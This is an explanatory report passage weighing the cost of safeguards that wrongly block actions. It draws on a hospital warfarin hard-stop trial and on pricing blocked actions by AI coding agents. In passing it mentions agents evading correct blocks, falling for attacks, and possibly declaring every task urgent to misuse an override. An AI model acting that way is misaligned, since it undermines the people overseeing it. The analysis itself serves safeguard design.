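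These blocks are hard to classify as stopping either benign or dangerous actions. The software was correct about the risk of bleeding, but for some patients, going without one of the drugs was the greater risk. Penn Medicine reported in 2010 that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, which was sometimes justified, for instance for patients with HIV. A safeguard can therefore do net harm by blocking an action even when it has identified the danger correctly.

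### Did the block prevent more harm than it caused?

The trial was designed to measure changes in prescribing, so its results don't establish how many of the patients who received both drugs bled. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge this. They would have needed to review those patients' records to find out.

If clinicians in the block group had responded as the control group did, they would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111, so the block stopped about 85 extra orders. If those were spread evenly over the 52 patients, about 23 patients avoided the combination for at least ten minutes, while four received their treatment late or not at all. By this rough calculation, the block prevented more serious harm than it caused unless a delay was about six times as likely to cause serious harm as the combination was.

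Suppose that taking both drugs causes an extra serious bleed in 2% of patients. Sparing 23 patients the combination would then prevent about half a bleed. The four delays would cancel this benefit if each carried a 12% chance of equally serious harm. That chance is conceivable for a critically ill patient left without protection against infection, but it seems high for a one-day delay in warfarin. None of the four patients was harmed, but with so few patients, the true chance of harm could still be as high as one in two. The trial also couldn't have detected a difference of half a bleed between groups of about 50 patients.

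Four may be too high or too low an estimate of the harm the block added. The researchers looked for delays that were probably or definitely due to the block, and Strom and Schinnar give no matching count for the control group. A pharmacist's phone call can also persuade a clinician to drop a drug the patient needs. But a monthly review could have missed short delays.

So the ethics board's decision is not evidence that the block did more harm than good. The board could identify patients who had gone without necessary treatment, but not those who had avoided a bleed. Ethics boards have good reason to be stricter about harm that an experiment causes than about harm it fails to prevent. The hospitals kept the pharmacist's call. The share of orders it had discouraged was about a quarter of the block's, but the pharmacist could ask in each case why the patient needed both drugs.

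### What later reviews found

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops in various parts of medicine. Of the studies that measured how clinicians worked, 88% found an improvement, as did 79% of those that measured outcomes. TechTarget's article, which swaps these two percentages, reports that the outcomes included costs and numbers of tests as well as patients' health, and that only half of the studies that looked at patients' health found a benefit. Some of the benefits were substantial, such as fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic-type reactions to drugs.

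Hard stops changed behaviour more than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, the two worked about equally well. None of the studies compared how often hard and soft stops caused adverse events.

A hard stop is easier to justify when little depends on the blocked order. For example, a patient can usually wait for a duplicate blood test. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, a 2020 review, found that removing an option to order a test reduced testing and spending in all the studies that tried it, but a fall in testing doesn't show that all the missing tests were unnecessary.

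Clinicians also found ways around hard stops. In Powers and colleagues' review, ten studies covered users' experience, and three of them reported poor acceptance. In one, a hard stop required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a standard form, but they avoided the form and recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another, the researchers suspected that staff entered false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In the third, doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this left contradictory notes in the patient's record.

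False entries may do more damage than ignored warnings, which leave the record accurate. A false value can mislead the next doctor and any software that later checks the record. It also makes the block look successful, because fewer orders trigger it. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds in the acute care setting* (2023), a medication-safety newsletter article, recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to reduce workarounds. Powers and colleagues likewise found that blocks were better accepted where designers had involved users and revised the blocks in response to complaints.

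*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review, covers prescribing alerts of every kind. Of its 69 studies, 58 (84%) reported better prescribing. Only 10 or 11 measured patient outcomes (the abstract and the text give different counts), and seven of those found a benefit. One found a rise in infections after surgery, though its researchers considered the rate acceptable.

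About 89% of the studies without randomisation, a weaker design, reported improved prescribing, compared with 62% of the randomised trials. Most of the non-randomised studies compared periods before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and few allowed for seasonal changes, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Bell and colleagues count the Philadelphia trial as a success for prescribing and record its delays as unintended consequences that did no lasting damage.

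More direct evidence of harm comes from emergency departments. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, an article from December 2025, describes several departments that required a pharmacist to authorise certain drugs. The requirement caused dangerous delays and led to adverse outcomes. The hospitals later let clinicians override the block in an emergency and kept the pharmacist's review for other cases. The article gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

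### Delay when an agent is blocked

An agent's action can also be urgent. Suppose an online shop loses $1,000 an hour while it is down, and a safeguard blocks the agent's attempt to restart it. If an engineer approves the restart after five minutes, the block costs about $83. If the block happens at midnight and nobody sees it until 8 a.m., it costs $8,000.

Tests such as AmPermBench and TACT-Bench count the tasks an agent completes, but they don't measure how much worse things get while a task waits. A developer could add this by labelling test actions with the harm an hour's delay would cause. The emergency departments' solution could also work for agents: an authorised person could release an urgent action at once and have it reviewed afterwards. This makes sense only if the action is reversible or the delay would do more harm than the action is likely to do. The authorised person must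 also be reachable, and the agent shouldn't be able to use the override because it could declare every task urgent.

The trial's numbers don't carry over to AI agents. A day without a drug can kill a patient, while most blocks on coding agents delay their users by minutes. The clinicians were also trained to weigh the risk they were asked about, unlike many people who use agents to run commands they couldn't write themselves. And the hospital block applied one fixed rule to two drugs, so the researchers could examine all of its effects patient by patient. A classifier for agents has to classify thousands of kinds of action and will misclassify some of them, which the warfarin rule was very unlikely to do.

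## Pricing wrongful blocks: a worked example for one coding team

A coding team can compare wrongful blocks with the harm a safeguard prevents by pricing both in dollars. In the example below, wrongful blocks cost a team of 50 developers about $16,700 a month, while the safeguard prevents harm worth up to $90,000. If serious harm is much rarer than the example assumes, wrongful blocks cost more than the safeguard saves. Most of the inputs are assumptions, which a team should replace with its own figures.

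### What the blocks cost

The monthly cost is the number of wrongful blocks, *N*, times the average cost of one:

*N* × (*q*₁*c*₁ + *q*₂*c*₂ + *q*₃*c*₃ + *q*₄*c*₄).

Each *q* is the probability of a consequence and each *c* is its cost. The four consequences are that the agent retries, the user loses time, the task fails, and the user stops using the agent. One block can have several of these consequences.

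Suppose each developer gives an agent five 200-action tasks a day, 20 working days a month. The team's agents then take a million actions a month. They receive 700 denials if the rate is 7 per 10,000 actions, as in the Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues. Counting all 700 as wrongful gives an upper limit on the cost. As in the snapshot, the agent recovers after four denials in seven and stops to wait for the user after the rest. The example also assumes that one stop in 10 ruins an overnight run.

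| Consequence | Number | Cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recovers | 400 | $0.50 | $200 |
| User loses 15 minutes | 300 | $25 | $7,500 |
| Overnight run is lost as well | 30 | $300 | $9,000 |
| User gives up the agent | 0 | – | $0 |
| All | 700 blocks | about $24 per block | $16,700 |

The $0.50 pays for about five extra tool calls. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) assumes that an agent fixing a bug makes 25 calls and reads 400,000 tokens, or 16,000 per call. At assumed prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, each call costs roughly $0.09.

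The user's time costs $25 because the example values it at $100 an hour. Herbold puts the yearly cost of a developer at $100,000 to $250,000, depending on experience, or about $48 to $120 an hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a median annual wage of $135,980 for software developers in May 2025, or $65 an hour before the employer's other costs.

The 15 minutes are less certain. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* reports that programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code again after an interruption. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed what seem to be the same 10,000 recorded sessions and found that programmers made their first edit within a minute in 10% of sessions, but took more than half an hour in about 30%. Those long delays add at least nine minutes to the average. However, the recordings don't show why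 the previous session ended, and some of the programmers who took longest were probably debugging. A user who only has to approve a push may need a few seconds. Herbold found no estimates of how long developers take to resolve a problem that an agent hands back to them, and assumed one to four hours.

When an agent stops to wait for an answer, the team also loses the work it would have done in that time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the cost of asking as a fee for the human's answer plus a charge for each period of waiting. If somebody has a 1 in 10 chance of answering each hour, the expected wait is 10 hours. The agent should search longer for its own solution when asking costs more. In one example, it asks immediately if submitting a question costs 1.5 units or less, but only after six failed searches if it costs 60. By the same logic, an agent working overnight should try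 more permitted routes before it stops.

The 30 blocks that ruin overnight runs are 4% of the total but account for 58% of the cost. The team would therefore save slightly more by letting the agent carry on with the rest of the job after a block than by halving the number of wrongful blocks.

The budget also depends on someone being able to overrule the safeguard. Nobody could in the test by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, and almost every benign task with a permanent block failed. If each of the 300 stops in the example cost the team a $300 task, wrongful blocks would cost $97,700 a month, more than the harm the safeguard prevents.

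The example assumes that nobody stops using the agent. If one developer did, and the agent had been saving that person 10 hours a month, the team would lose $12,000 worth of time over a year. The vendor would lose a subscription and should count only the lost profit, as with declined card payments.

### When people switch the safeguard off

Suppose that without a safeguard the team would suffer two harms a month, each costing $50,000. A safeguard that catches 90% of them prevents $90,000 of harm a month on average. If wrongful blocks lead developers to do 10% of their work in bypass mode, and that work is as risky as the rest, the team loses $9,000 of this protection. It also saves $1,670 in wrongful-block costs, because the safeguard doesn't check that work. The safeguard's monthly net benefit falls from $73,300 to about $66,000.

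The 10% bypass rate is an assumption, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode before auto mode became the default. If the bypassed work is typical, a higher rate reduces the safeguard's benefits and costs by the same proportion, so a safeguard worth having at 10% would still be worth having at 50%, though it would do less good.

However, the bypassed work probably isn't typical, because developers have the most reason to switch the safeguard off where it stops them most, such as when they administer production systems. If the bypassed 10% of work carried half of the risk, the team would lose $45,000 of protection and the net benefit would fall to about $30,000.

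Bypass mode may also remove safeguards other than the one that annoyed people. In Codex, a user who switches to Full Access to avoid the reviewer also loses the sandbox. If the sandbox would prevent $700,000 of harm a month if used for all the work, doing 10% of the work without it costs $70,000, which is more than the $66,000 the reviewer still contributes. The team would then be better off without the reviewer, provided that everyone stayed in the sandbox.

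Standing permissions partly disable a safeguard, and their cost is hard to estimate by counting the actions they exempt. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studied the exceptions that security teams add to detection rules after false alarms. Of the exceptions based on a file's path, 64.1% relied on the filename alone, so an attacker could escape detection by choosing the right name. An allow-rule for an agent can have the same flaw. It might cover 1% of last month's actions but let through every attack by someone who knows about the rule.

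### The break-even probability

The same costs can tell a safeguard when to block a single action. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *c* the cost of a wrongful block and *L* the loss if a harmful action runs. Blocking costs *c* if the action is harmless, which is (1 − *p*)*c* on average. Letting it run costs *pL* on average. The two are equal when

*p* = *c* / (*c* + *L*).

Above this probability, blocking is cheaper. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the same threshold for any classifier whose two kinds of error have different costs. If *c* is $24, the break-even probability is about 1 in 2,100 for a loss of $50,000 and about 11% for a loss of $200.

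In the example, the safeguard stops an average of 1.8 harmful actions a month, so about one in 390 of its blocks is correct. That rate is more than five times the break-even probability for a $50,000 loss, so the safeguard is worth having even though more than 99% of its blocks are wrongful.

The formula assumes that a correct block costs nothing, but a correct block can also interrupt the user. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns against this kind of error. He cites a published table of loan costs that included a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. If every block costs $24, right or wrong, the break-even probability becomes *c*/*L*. For a $200 loss it rises from 11% to 12%, and for a $50,000 loss it hardly changes.

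A bigger practical problem is that a classifier's score may not be a real probability. Elkan shows how to correct a score when dangerous cases are rarer in use than in training. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmless and dangerous actions gives an action a 99.9% chance of being dangerous. If only one action in 500,000 is dangerous in the team's work, the corrected probability is about 0.2%. That is high enough to justify a block if the loss would be $50,000, but far too low for an equally rare loss of $200.

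Many safeguards return a verdict without a score. For these, the team can group past blocks by rule and check what share of each group was right. If a rule guards against losses of about $200 and only one in 50 of its blocks is right, the team should relax it.

### Why irreversible actions justify more wrongful blocks

An action that nobody can undo has a larger *L*, so the team should block it at a lower probability of harm. Deleting a folder might cost $200 if a developer can restore it from a backup in two hours, and $50,000 if no backup exists. At $24 per wrongful block, the team should accept up to about eight wrongful blocks to prevent the $200 loss and about 2,100 to prevent the $50,000 loss.

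*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper about agents that take spoken requests, gives a similar rule for when an agent should ask before acting. In its example, if an action is reversible, the agent should ask unless it is at least 85% sure that the user wants it. If a mistake would be irreversible and 10 times as costly, the threshold rises to 97%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise argues that two runs with the same risk of failure can call for different decisions, because some errors are easy to repair while others, such as an email sent to the wrong person, may be impossible to undo. Counting dangerous actions hides these differences. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* found that two agents each fell for 20% of attacks, but one's damage score, which includes the cost of recovery, was 89 times the other's.

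A large possible loss still doesn't justify blocking everything when dangerous actions are rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* tested a guard with a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for missing the worst actions, and found that sending almost every action to a human gave the lowest total penalty. But two-thirds of its 125 test actions were dangerous, a far higher share than the coding team faces. For the team, missing a dangerous action costs about 2,100 times as much as a wrongful block, but blocking all million actions would still cost $24 million a month to prevent $100,000 of harm.

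The cost of a block also varies with the time of day. A block that stops the user and ruins an overnight run costs $325, so for a $200 loss the break-even probability rises to 62%. An agent working alone at night should be allowed to take minor, reversible actions that a safeguard might reasonably block during the day, if blocking them would end the run.

### How to estimate the inputs

A team can take most of the inputs from records it already has, though each source has a weakness.

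| Input | Where to find it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks | The safeguard's logs | Timeouts and full denials may look alike |
| Share that were wrongful | Overrides, appeals and a reread sample | Few people appeal after the agent has recovered |
| Recoveries | Later actions that reach the same result | The agent may have evaded a correct block |
| Time lost | Time from the denial to the next useful step | The user may have been at lunch |
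| Lost users | Use of the agent in the following month | Users who meet blocks do different work |

Before pricing the stops in its logs, the team should separate blocks from clarification questions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, so a complaint that follows a denial may have nothing to do with it. The team should compare the rate of complaints after denials with the rate after similar actions that ran.

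Comparing tasks that met a block with tasks that didn't can overstate how many failures the blocks caused, because blocks may be more common in harder tasks. Suppose the agent completes 90% of routine tasks and 60% of production tasks, a fifth of all tasks are production work, and blocks never cause a failure. If blocks occur in 1% of routine tasks and 10% of production tasks, the agent completes about 69% of the tasks with a block and 84% of those without. The gap arises only because production tasks make up a larger share of the tasks with a block.

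The same error can make blocks look beneficial. Heavy users encounter more blocks because their agents take more actions, and they are also less likely to abandon the product, so a simple comparison might find that people who encountered a block were more likely to stay. To avoid both errors, the team could randomly give some developers a more lenient version of the safeguard for reversible actions, then compare the two full groups, including those who never encountered a block.

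*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payment company Stripe lets a small random share of suspicious payments through to learn how many are fraudulent. In the paper's invented example, the system flags 100,000 payments out of a million and releases 5% of them, and 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments turn out to be fraudulent. This implies that about 80,000 of the flagged payments were fraudulent. If another 10,000 fraudulent payments went unflagged, the system caught 89% of all fraud. Stripe releases fewer of the payments with the highest fraud scores, because those are the most likely to be fraudulent and reveal the least about borderline cases.

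Random release would be expensive for agents. Releasing 5% of the 700 blocked actions would let 35 run each month, which would save about $835 in wrongful-block costs but add an expected $4,500 of harm. The team would also see a released action cause serious harm only about once in 11 months. Random release is more useful for actions that the team can undo or run in a disposable copy of the workspace.

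### Which input changes the verdict

The table changes one input at a time. The last column gives the safeguard's net monthly benefit when 10% of the work is in bypass mode, except in the row that changes this share.

| Input | In the example | Changed to | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $66,000 |
| Cost of a developer's hour | $100 | $120 | $65,000 |
| Denials after which the agent recovers | 400 of 700 | 0 of 700 | $46,000 |
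| Work in bypass mode | 10% | 50% | $37,000 |
| Time a stop costs the user | 15 minutes | 2 hours | $19,000 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% | $12,000 |
| Denials per 10,000 actions | 7 | 40 | −$5,000 |
| Loss from each harm | $50,000 | $5,000 | −$7,000 |
| Serious harms without a safeguard | 2 a month | 1 a year | −$12,000 |

The number of denials can change whether the blocks are worth their cost, but a team can count them in its logs within days. The amount of harm the blocks prevent is much harder to know. The blocks pay for themselves if the team would suffer more than about $18,600 of harm a month without them, which is one $50,000 harm every 11 or 12 weeks. Developers on the team could easily disagree about whether their agents would cause that much harm, and they wouldn't have the records to settle it.

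A year without harms doesn't settle the question either. If nobody used bypass mode, the safeguard would let through only about two or three of the 24 harms expected in a year, so a team could see none by luck. A harm-free year with the safeguard off would be better evidence, because at the break-even rate the chance of no $50,000 harm in 12 months is only about 1%. But it would be weak evidence about rarer disasters. A loss of $5 million once in 10 years averages about $42,000 a month, enough to justify all the blocks in the example.

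The denials themselves are probably the cheapest source of evidence. At two minutes each, a developer could reread all 700 in about 23 hours, which would cost $2,300 a month. Over a year, the developer should find about 22 seriously harmful actions if the example's assumptions are right. The developer must be accurate, though. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, language models playing three kinds of reviewer agreed only moderately, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. If the developer mistook just 1% of the harmless denials for serious harm, that would add seven false cases a month to the 1.8 real ones, and the team would overestimate its risk almost fivefold. A colleague could remove most of this error in under an hour a month by rechecking only the eight or nine cases the developer marked as seriously harmful.
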